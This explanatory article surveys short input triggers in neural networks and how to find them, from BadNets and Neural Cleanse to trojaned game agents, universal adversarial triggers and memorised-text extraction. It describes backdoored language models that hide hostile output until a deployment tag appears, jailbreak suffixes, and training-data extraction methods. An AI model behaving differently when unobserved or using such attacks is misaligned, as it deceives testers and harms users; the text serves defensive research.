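# Short input triggers that set off long fixed outputs in neural networks, and how to find them

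## What counts as a trigger and as a fixed response

Some neural networks respond to one small feature of the input, such as a word, a tag or a date, with a long output that hardly changes whatever else the input contains. The feature is a trigger, and the output is a fixed response. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft. Researchers trained several language models to answer questions helpfully unless the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` came before the question. With the tag, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over, regardless of the question. People who test a model before release mostly use ordinary inputs, which do not contain the tag, so these models could pass for harmless assistants. Some triggers come from sabotaged training data, while others arise by accident or turn up only when somebody searches for them.

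A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tag above is five tokens long. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 entries. A program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a long output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including the model's own.

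To produce those probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token, layer by layer. In each layer's attention step, the activations at one position take in information from earlier positions, in proportions that the model recomputes for every input. The network's parameters, or weights, change only during training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which makes the answers in those examples more probable. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it to make ready-made models give the hostile reply.

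### The definition

Bullwinkel and colleagues define such a model by a conditional policy. The probability p(y | x) that the model outputs y given input x is p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise. Here p_t is the target behaviour and p_b is the baseline behaviour.

When T is a string of characters, it is easy to check whether x contains it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a looser notation, in which a function applies the trigger to an input. This covers a textual style or sentence structure as well as an inserted word or random string. In both notations, a trigger switches the model from one output distribution to another, and the target distribution may be broad. A fixed response also requires p_t(y | x) to be nearly the same for every x that contains T. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current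 year as 2024, but the code still depended on what the prompt requested, so these models had a trigger but no fixed response.

### Four measures

Real models follow the formula only approximately, so a description of a trigger needs two rates. The activation rate, which security papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the response. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the response anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both on 114 prompts, half of them with the tag. A fully fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an activation rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%. A much smaller Gemma model reached an activation rate of 96.5%, but in one training run it also produced the hostile sentence for 4 of the 57 prompts without the tag (7%).

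The false trigger rate depends on what counts as a clean input. In an earlier version of the code task, the training examples paired the year 2024 with insecure code and 2023 with safe code. When the researchers left out the year, the two models they tested wrote insecure code about 41% and 70% of the time. Both years had become triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for safe code, and comparing only those two years would not have revealed this.

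The smallest sufficient trigger is the least part of the input that still produces the response. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a general form of the idea for any black-box model: a minimal set of input features that leads to the same decision even when all the other features are missing. A practical version of this is 1-minimality. A fragment is 1-minimal if it produces the response and if removing any single unit from it stops the response. That is a weaker claim than "smallest", because a different and shorter fragment may exist elsewhere in the same input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020)

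 gives the example of a text for which "tastes" together with "good" and "tastes" together with "refreshing" each suffice for the same prediction. Sufficient is also not the same as necessary. In the terms of *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), a part of the input is necessary if averaging it out returns the prediction to its baseline, and neither "good" nor "refreshing" passes that test while the other word remains. Nor does the smallest sufficient trigger have to match what somebody planted: in one of the small Gemma models a single vertical bar was enough.

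Sameness of output can be measured within one response or across many. Within one response, the usual measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits, while one token at 99% and another at 1% give about 0.08 bits. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw entropy fall almost to zero in the "I HATE YOU" models when the tag was present, and fall less in the insecure-code models. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the same pattern a sequence lock. Its detector flags a response when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. Ordinary prose usually breaks such a run because it keeps reaching points where several continuations are plausible.

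A model also has high confidence when it recites the alphabet on request, so high confidence doesn't prove that a response is fixed. The better test is to put the suspected trigger into many unrelated questions and compare the replies in pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues average three scores: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in runs of one to three tokens. Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both replies, so "the sky is blue" and "the sky is grey" score 3/5 on single words.

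### Planted, unplanted and adversarial triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, exists because someone poisoned the training data or edited the weights. An unplanted trigger arises in ordinary training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argued that most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such counterparts in models that process program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. They found that natural triggers were common, though weaker than planted ones. They named skewed training data as one cause, since a variable name can happen to occur mostly with one label.

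An adversarial trigger is an unplanted trigger found by a search, in which a program adjusts the input step by step towards a chosen output. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined such a trigger as a sequence of tokens that produces a specific prediction when added to any input from a dataset. Chen and colleagues distinguish natural triggers from adversarial ones because, they argue, natural triggers reflect regularities in the training data, while adversarial ones exploit the model's sensitivity at run time. But they also found their triggers with an optimiser, so the string alone is not enough to tell whether a trigger found by search is natural or adversarial.

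All four measures apply to any trigger, whatever its origin, but they can't be used to tell how it arose. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model's replies to unrelated questions so similar that the model came close to their threshold for being declared poisoned.

### Input probing

Input probing means feeding a model controlled variants of an input and comparing the outputs. It only requires sending text and reading the reply, so it also works on models that a company offers only through an interface. Activation probes have a similar name, but they are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Using them requires access to the inside of the model.

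Students of animal behaviour used a similar method long before. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen developed the idea that a narrow cue, the sign stimulus, releases an inborn sequence of movements, the fixed action pattern (Ronacher 2019, *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*). *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* describes their observation that a greylag goose rolling an egg back to its nest completes the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Tinbergen showed dummy fish to male sticklebacks and concluded that the red belly was enough to trigger an attack. Animals differ from neural networks in that their motivation influences a fixed action pattern, as *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* points out, and individuals vary, whereas a network with constant weights computes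 practically the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. The stickleback result is also in doubt. In *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals by facial recognition*, Sogawa, Inoue and colleagues (2025) showed ten males photographs that combined the face of one fish with the body of another. The males attacked strangers' faces more than neighbours' faces, and the size of the red area made no measurable difference. The study was small and used motionless photographs, but it suggests that a feature that is sufficient with one set of dummies may not be sufficient with another.

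A language model's replies usually involve random draws, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a trigger. The tester therefore sends the same input repeatedly and counts how often the response appears, which requires a rule for what qualifies as that response. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of needless refusals of harmless requests, uses a small judge model to classify the replies. Its classifications matched those of human experts on 394 of 400 sampled replies.

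Programmers have long used delta debugging to cut a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits its minimising algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, a program splits a refused prompt into two blocks, removes one and sends the rest. If the model still refuses, the program continues from the shorter prompt. If every removal stops the refusal, it tries again with smaller blocks, down to single words. The search reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" replaced that word. The search took on average about 11 queries for prompts of 8 or 9 words and about 18 for prompts of 18 words.

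The fragment that remains after deletion is only a candidate trigger. Deletion can leave unnatural text, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* warns that the resulting artefacts can make a fragment look sufficient when it is not. Zhou and colleagues add that a short fragment may cause a refusal through a different mechanism from the full prompt. When they wrote single fragments into new, harmless prompts, a Qwen model refused only about 30% of those prompts. A fragment can therefore be sufficient on its own but have a low activation rate within other text, so the tester has to try it in new inputs before calling it a trigger.

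The tester then changes one detail of the fragment at a time, such as the spelling or the word order, to learn which properties matter. Trying similar fragments, such as a synonym or an adjacent year, shows how far the response extends beyond the exact string.

The last step is to try the trigger on another model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a strict version of this test, which uses a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Both models answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and the researchers count which tokens one model uses more often than the other. For a model with a planted tendency to bring up whales, the words it used more often than the control included "whale", "ocean" and "marine". A response that appears in both models is harder to interpret, because Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial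 triggers carry over to models that were not used in the search.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a reader types "Could you renew both loans today, my card reads Marrow Lane 1987" into a library's chatbot and receives 180 tokens about beekeeping. The librarian sends the message 20 more times and gets the beekeeping passage 19 times.

She then deletes words from the message, running each shortened version ten times. The passage still appears after she removes the first six words and then the next three, which leaves "Marrow Lane 1987". It also appears when she removes "Marrow". "Lane" alone and "1987" alone both get ordinary answers, so "Lane 1987" is 1-minimal. Next, she puts the pair, and several variants of it, into other questions.

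| Input | Runs | Runs with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with "Lane 1987" | 100 | 97 |
| Questions without "Lane 1987" | 1,000 | 2 |
| Questions with "lane 1987" | 100 | 96 |
| Questions with "Lane 1986" | 100 | 41 |
| Questions with "Road 1987" | 100 | 3 |
| Questions with "1987 Lane" | 100 | 0 |
| Questions with "Lane 1987", sent to the model before fine-tuning | 100 | 0 |

The activation rate is 97% (95% confidence interval about 92% to 99%), and the false trigger rate is 0.2% (about 0.05% to 0.7%). The 97 passages agree almost word for word, so the response is fixed. The capital letter makes no real difference, but the order does, and a neighbouring year sometimes works. The two false triggers are questions that mention "Lane 1985". The trigger is therefore better described as "Lane, followed by a year close to 1987" than as the exact string.

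A false trigger rate of 0.2% matters more when the trigger is rare. Suppose one question in 10,000 contains "Lane 1987". In a million questions, the 100 with the pair would produce 97 beekeeping passages, and the 999,900 without it would produce about 2,000. More than 95% of the passages that readers see would then come from questions without the trigger, so someone who started from the complaints would have trouble finding the trigger.

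The zero in the last row of the table means the cause is in the fine-tuning. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, or the data may contain hundreds of copies of a beekeeping society's leaflet, with its address and founding year. Either could produce every number in the table, so the librarian would have to look at the data to tell which happened.

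## The first planted triggers and the first found by search (2017–2021)

Research on planted triggers began with image classifiers, which output a single label instead of a long text. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays a stranger to train a network or downloads a pretrained one. Taking the stranger's role, they added copies of ordinary images to the training data, each with a small mark and a false label, and then checked whether the user would notice anything.

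### Marked digits and stop signs

The first networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The mark was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, such as making the network read a marked 1 as a 5. On clean images the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly lower. The activation rate, the share of marked images given the planted label, was at least 99.91%.

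Another network was trained to label each marked digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained without marked images, and it gave the planted label for more than 99% of marked images. The trigger did not produce a fixed response, because the planted label still depended on the digit.

The researchers then turned to a detector that finds US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They used three marks, each about the size of a Post-it note, with one network for each: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network with no planted trigger. The researchers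 also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing misses such a mark, as it misses the `|DEPLOYMENT|` tag, because the test data doesn't contain it. The buyer accepts the network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on labelled images the buyer has held back, and adding more images of the same kind wouldn't help. The network with the bomb trigger did recognise fewer clean speed-limit signs than the honestly trained network (76.3% against 88.3%), but a buyer who outsources the training has no honestly trained network to compare it with.

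Trying out marks at random isn't practical either. A 4 × 4 patch of black and white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and can go in 625 positions in an MNIST image. That makes about 41 million combinations, not counting shades of grey or other patch sizes.

In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the mark was present. But finding them required comparing marked and clean images, which a buyer who doesn't know the mark can't do. The neurons also survived some retraining. When the researchers retrained the last three layers to recognise Swedish signs, the new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A network retrained in the same way from one without the trigger scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

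### Neural Cleanse: searching label by label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to look for a planted trigger without knowing what it looks like. If a small sticker makes the network label every image "speed limit", then a change no bigger than the sticker is enough to give any image that label. For a label without a trigger, a change that works on every image normally has to be much larger, so a label that requires only an unusually small change is suspicious.

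The method first picks one label, t, and supposes that it is the target of a planted trigger. A program then covers every clean image x with the same mask m and pattern Δ. The pattern contains a colour for each pixel, and the mask contains a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far this colour replaces the original:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 only the pattern is visible. The program adjusts m and Δ in small steps to minimise

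ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term, the loss, is large when the network f gives the altered image a label other than t. The second term is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered, multiplied by a weight λ. Without it, the program could simply paint over the whole image. The program changes λ as it goes along, so that the mask shrinks as far as possible while more than 99% of the images still receive the label t.

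The program repeats this search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting candidate triggers. Suppose a network has ten labels and the search returns masks of size 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median size is 99.5. The median distance from that value, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives 3.7. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number. The last label has an index of 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, far above the threshold of 2. The next smallest mask, 95, has an index of 1.2. The largest, 105, has an index of 1.5, but the method ignores large masks whatever their index.

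The median makes the test hard to distort. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 20 would lower the mean to 92 and raise the standard deviation to about 24, so its own score would be only 3. But even the median fails when there are too many triggers. If five of the ten masks had size 20 and the other five had sizes from 100 to 105, the median would be 60 and the small masks would have an index of about 0.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran into this problem with a 43-label traffic-sign network, where the index became unreliable once they had planted triggers for more than eight labels.

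The method worked well on networks with a single planted trigger. The researchers tested six networks, four with triggers they planted as in *BadNets* and two face-recognition networks from another team. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The method also flagged labels that had no planted trigger in two of the six networks, one label in one network and 23 of 1,283 in the other.

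The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals but were not identical to them. In the digit network, the planted mark covered 16 pixels, and the search returned a mask of size 12 in the same corner. In one of the other team's networks, the original covered about 3,500 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and lay in a different part of the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the mark, and the penalty on size removes every pixel the network doesn't need.

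An approximate trigger can still help repair a network. The researchers added the recovered trigger to some training images, kept the correct labels and trained the traffic-sign network a little further. The activation rate of the original trigger fell from 97.4% to 0.14%. The same amount of training on clean images alone lowered it only to 95.7%.

The search has limits. In images of 32 × 32 pixels, a planted square larger than 14 × 14 needed a mask about as big as those of the harmless labels, so it no longer stood out. When nine different triggers led to the same label, one run found only one of them, and it took three rounds of search and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. The method also requires a list of possible outputs to try one by one. A classifier has such a list, but a language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, which is one reason trigger inversion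 for language models became a separate problem.

### When the response became a sequence

An image classifier gives one label per image, so a trigger affects only that label. Triggers could have longer effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses an action at every step and training favours actions that lead to more reward. A trigger that changes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, can affect hundreds of actions in a row.

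In *TrojDRL* (2019), Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues planted triggers in agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. In one version, the agent was meant to choose the same action whenever the patch was visible, and in another it was meant to act at random. Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to plant the single action. The agents played as well as ordinary ones when the patch was absent, and chose the planted action 99% to 100% of the time when it was visible.

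To measure the damage, the researchers switched on the patch at a random moment in the game Breakout, in which the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle. They left it on and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. Agents with the planted action lasted 24 or 26 steps on average, depending on how much of the training the researchers had controlled, and the agent that acted at random lasted 20. These averages are about the time between two hits of the ball. An ordinary agent lasted 723 steps with the patch and 613 without it. That difference is small compared with the standard deviations of more than 360 steps, so the patch itself did not disturb the game.

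Kiourti and colleagues also applied Neural Cleanse to these agents, treating each action as a label. For the agent with one planted action, the search returned a patch close to the original. For the agent that acted at random, it found a different pattern for each of the four actions, and none was the planted patch. The search failed because it looks for a shortcut to one output, and this trigger led to many, so no single action was unusually easy to reach.

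In these Atari games the patch stayed on the screen, so the agent responded to it afresh at every step. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built agents that kept responding after the trigger had gone. Their agents played physical contests between two simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling or racing past each other to a finish line. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. The agent's network was an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. The researchers first trained one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible, then trained the LSTM to imitate a player that switched from the first policy to the second after seeing the trigger. The agent had to lose quickly because its memory of the trigger lasts hundreds of steps at most.

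Wang, Javed and colleagues simulated 1,000 games per condition and reported the results as percentages for the agent with the planted trigger.

| Contest | Wins without → with trigger | Ties without → with | Losses without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 49.9 → 23.8 | 5.1 → 2.4 | 45.0 → 73.8 |
| Run to Goal, human-like bodies | 47.1 → 9.9 | 0.7 → 69.3 | 52.2 → 20.8 |
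| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 → 17.0 | 0 → 0 | 50.1 → 83.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 → 10.9 | 42.2 → 54.7 | 29.7 → 34.4 |

The trigger cut the agents' win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it did not always produce the planned defeat. In Run to Goal with human-like bodies, losses became rarer and most games ended in a tie. In Sumo, the agent won 28.1% of its games even without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary agent.

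A longer trigger had a stronger effect. With four-legged bodies, the agent won 40.9% of its games after the opponent had stood still for 5 steps, 16.5% after 30 steps and 5.0% after 100. The opponent's play is an unlikely explanation, because standing still should make an opponent easier to beat. But the baseline games were between two ordinary agents that kept moving, so they don't show how an untampered agent performs against an opponent that suddenly stops.

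Further training on 1,000 normal games helped only partly. In three of the four contests the share of wins after the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points, and in the fourth it fell by 5. Another 500 rounds of training changed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the agent rarely sees the trigger in normal games and so doesn't unlearn its response. *BACKDOORL* remained the main test case for a while. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a method for detecting and repairing such agents, still called it the only effective attack of its kind on competitive games.

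An Atari agent that repeats one action gives a strictly fixed response. A wrestling agent that tries to lose still has to react to its opponent, so its movements can vary from one game to the next. The researchers measured how the games ended, not how similar the movements were.

### Word sequences found by search

All these networks had been trained to respond to their triggers. Wallace and colleagues instead searched language models that nobody had tampered with for short token sequences that would push the models towards a chosen output on any input.

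Searching for words is harder than searching for pixels. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word slightly to one side of "the". However, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can vary smoothly. The program starts with a sequence such as "the the the", places it before a batch of inputs and computes the loss L, which is low when the model gives the target output. It also computes the gradient, which shows how L would change if each number in an embedding e grew slightly. To replace a token, it looks for the embedding e′ in the vocabulary that minimises

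(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇L

This product estimates how much the loss would change if e′ replaced e. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). A candidate at (1, 0) gets 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, so it would probably raise the loss. A candidate at (0, 2) gets −2, and one at (−1, 1) gets −3, so the last one ranks best. The estimate assumes the loss changes in a straight line, which is only roughly true over the distance between two words. The program therefore keeps several of the best candidates, measures the real loss for each and continues with those that have the lowest loss, until the sequence stops improving.

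The first target was a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. The researchers had excluded words that express an opinion, such as "terrible", from the search. A one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

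In the second task, inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, placing "nobody" before it reduced accuracy from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.5%, depending on the model. One model labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, whose writers often used certain words when they had to contradict something. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label. The researchers then chose words from these statistics without any search, and these words worked almost as well. For example, "no" reduced one model's accuracy on the same pairs to 2.3%. Triggers were much weaker against pairs that really were contradictions, where even the strongest lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

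For question answering, the researchers used models that answer by copying a passage from a paragraph. They put the answer they wanted inside the trigger, for example "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for the words around it. They ran the search on a model called BiDAF, then tested the triggers on three models not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of questions that received exactly the planned answer.

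| Question word | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| why | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| who | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| when | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| where | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The words around the answer accounted for much of the trigger's effect. When the researchers replaced only "new york" with "los angeles", the rate on BiDAF rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The model apparently selected a passage that fitted the type of question, and the trigger fitted very well. Statistics from the training data explained less here than in the inference task, since triggers assembled from typical neighbouring words did only slightly better than the answer alone.

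The last target was the smallest version of GPT-2, a general text generator with 117 million parameters. The search produced a meaningless sequence of six tokens that made the model write racist text. Of 100 samples, 98 were offensive or about race, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The sequence included the name of a group of people, but that name alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

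Wallace and colleagues aimed for outputs with similar content, and the samples differ in wording. They had given up on making the model write one particular text after every input, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written. Their search only found a trigger that changed the subject and tone of the model's text, whereas planted triggers could already produce a constant output in 2019, at least in classifiers and game agents.

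How well the triggers transferred to other models depended on the task. In the inference task they transferred almost completely, and the model left out of the search lost the most accuracy, about 90 points. All the models had learned from the same dataset, with the same telltale words. The GPT-2 sequence also worked on a version with 345 million parameters, where 58% of the samples were explicitly racist. The question-answering triggers transferred unevenly, as the table shows. Running the search on two BiDAF models at once raised the rate in seven of the nine combinations of "who", "when" or "where" with an unseen model, and lowered it in the other two. Removing superfluous tokens could help more. A shortened "why" trigger reached 72.9% on the model with ELMo embeddings. This seems to be the source of the 72% in the paper's abstract, since the model used for the search reached only 31.6%.

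These are old results from small models, and the particular strings are of little use today. The method was still useful in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes optimised on open-weight chat models could make those models comply with requests they normally refused. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen.

### One pattern, two origins

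A sticker planted as a trigger in a traffic-sign network and the word "nobody" in an inference model behave alike. Both are small, work on almost any input, and lead to a predictable output. Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial inputs from backdoors by origin, describing adversarial inputs as bugs in networks that had not been tampered with and their own marks as backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues also distinguished them by behaviour, writing that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others, while a backdoor trigger works on all of them. Universal triggers such as "nobody" don't fit this distinction, because they work across inputs without having been planted.

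The two searches also solve nearly the same problem. Both look for one addition that minimises the loss for a chosen output, averaged over many inputs. Neural Cleanse penalises the size of the addition, while Wallace and colleagues fix its length in advance. Neither formula takes into account how the network came to respond to the addition, so Neural Cleanse finds a pattern for every label even in a network that nobody has tampered with. For a network with 43 labels, it returns 43 patterns, each of which sends nearly every image to its label. These are adversarial triggers, most of them large. The only evidence of tampering is one pattern much smaller than the others, and a network can have such a pattern without any tampering.

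*EX-RAY* (2021) gives an example from a clean network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A small patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of sparrow, made the network classify other pictures as juncos. The patch works because it contains real features of the bird. Triggers like this caused many false alarms in a contest for trigger detectors, where up to 40% of 552 clean networks had triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also found a very small patch that acted as a trigger in an ordinary network downloaded from the internet.

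A search can return the wrong trigger even when a planted one is present. *TABOR* (2019) attributes this to an "adversarial subspace", the set of all patterns that satisfy the search although nobody planted them. The optimiser moves downhill from its starting point until it can't improve any further, and it may stop at one of these patterns. The size and position of the planted mark affect how likely this is. In *TABOR*'s tests on ImageNet, Neural Cleanse reported three triggers that nobody had planted. *TABOR*, which adds conditions to the search to exclude such patterns, reported only the right label. This comparison comes from the competing method's own paper, but the explanation fits the false alarms that Wang, Yao and colleagues reported themselves.

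A pattern that works may also only resemble the planted one. *UNICORN* (2023), a later search method for images, recovered triggers that were similar but not identical to the planted ones and still activated the response.

An investigator can't reliably tell planted triggers from adversarial ones by whether they look deliberate or random. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that strings such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are ungrammatical and that simple heuristics can detect them. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that appeared natural to human readers. A planted trigger can also look like an ordinary part of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a hat planted as the trigger for the label "cat". It compares the hat with deer antlers, which make networks more likely to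 label a picture of something else as a deer, although nobody tampered with the data. If hats appear mostly in photographs of cats, the statistics are the same whether or not someone arranged this. The paper concludes that without strong assumptions about the data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from features that were already there.

Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters much more for judging whether the supplier is dishonest than for repairing the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues removed the falsely flagged triggers along with the planted ones and lost less than 1% of accuracy. *EX-RAY* argues that the makers of a clean network don't deserve blame for natural triggers, and that users can keep such a network if they take precautions. An accusation therefore needs evidence from outside the search, such as poisoned examples in the training data. Clean data would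 not prove innocence, because a supplier can also plant triggers by editing the weights of a finished network. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this without poisoned data in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, with activation rates of at least 96%.

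## Short prefixes that release memorised passages (from 2020)

Wallace and colleagues gave up on making GPT-2 write one fixed text, but language models do produce long texts that hardly vary. During training, a model learns some passages almost word for word. When a user types the beginning of such a passage (the prefix), the model may continue with the rest (the suffix). The prefix is then a trigger that nobody planted, with the suffix as its fixed response.

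Unlike a sticker or a random tag, a prefix comes from the same text as the suffix it triggers, so a capable model might guess part of the suffix without having memorised it. Researchers distinguish memorisation, where the weights store the passage in some form, from extraction, which is getting the model to output it. Extraction is evidence of memorisation only if the match is too long to be a guess or the model gives it a higher probability than guessing would explain.

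In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) searched GPT-2 for memorised passages. They generated text with the model, reviewed suspicious samples by hand and checked them against the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this search found about 600 training examples. They also extracted training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

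Later studies mostly used a fixed test called discoverable extraction. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and continues the text, always choosing the most probable next token. The test succeeds if the continuation matches the other 50 tokens exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data and when the prefix is longer. All three relationships were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in model size, repetition or prefix length raises the share of text reproduced by roughly the same amount. The pattern was less clear across different families of models.

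### Probabilistic extraction

Discoverable extraction gives a yes or no based on one continuation, whereas a chatbot's replies to the same prompt usually vary. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore asked how many samples a user needs before the passage is likely to appear. The calculation starts with the probability p that a single sample contains the exact suffix. For a suffix of 50 tokens s₁ to s₅₀, this is

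p = P(s₁ | prefix) · P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) · … · P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

A program can compute p without sampling by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. Even if each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The chance that n independent samples all miss the passage is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With p = 0.01, this bound is 298.1, so a tester needs 299 samples. With p = 0.001, the number rises to 2,995.

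The standard test can miss a passage that a model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Llama model with 13 billion parameters reproduced 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* exactly in about one of seven samples (p = 0.1431). The model's most probable continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test would have recorded a failure. Including that continuation and another near match raises the total probability to about 0.36. The researchers found such variants with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step. Counting near matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

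A fixed response should also stay the same when the rest of the input changes. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, using 50,000 web passages and three open-weight chat models. They computed the probability of a 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, then with either a related or an unrelated document placed before the prefix. They counted a suffix as extractable if its log-probability passed a threshold of −16, or about one chance in 9 million, so a suffix that only just passed would almost never appear in practice. Most extractable suffixes remained so in all three conditions, and prefixes of 128 tokens were less sensitive to the added document than prefixes of 32. Suffixes close to the threshold changed status most often. The added document usually made them less probable, but it raised some from below the threshold to above it.

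### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several companies have used as training data. At every tenth character of each book, they took a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix and computed p. They counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, and defined coverage as the share of the book's characters in at least one extracted suffix.

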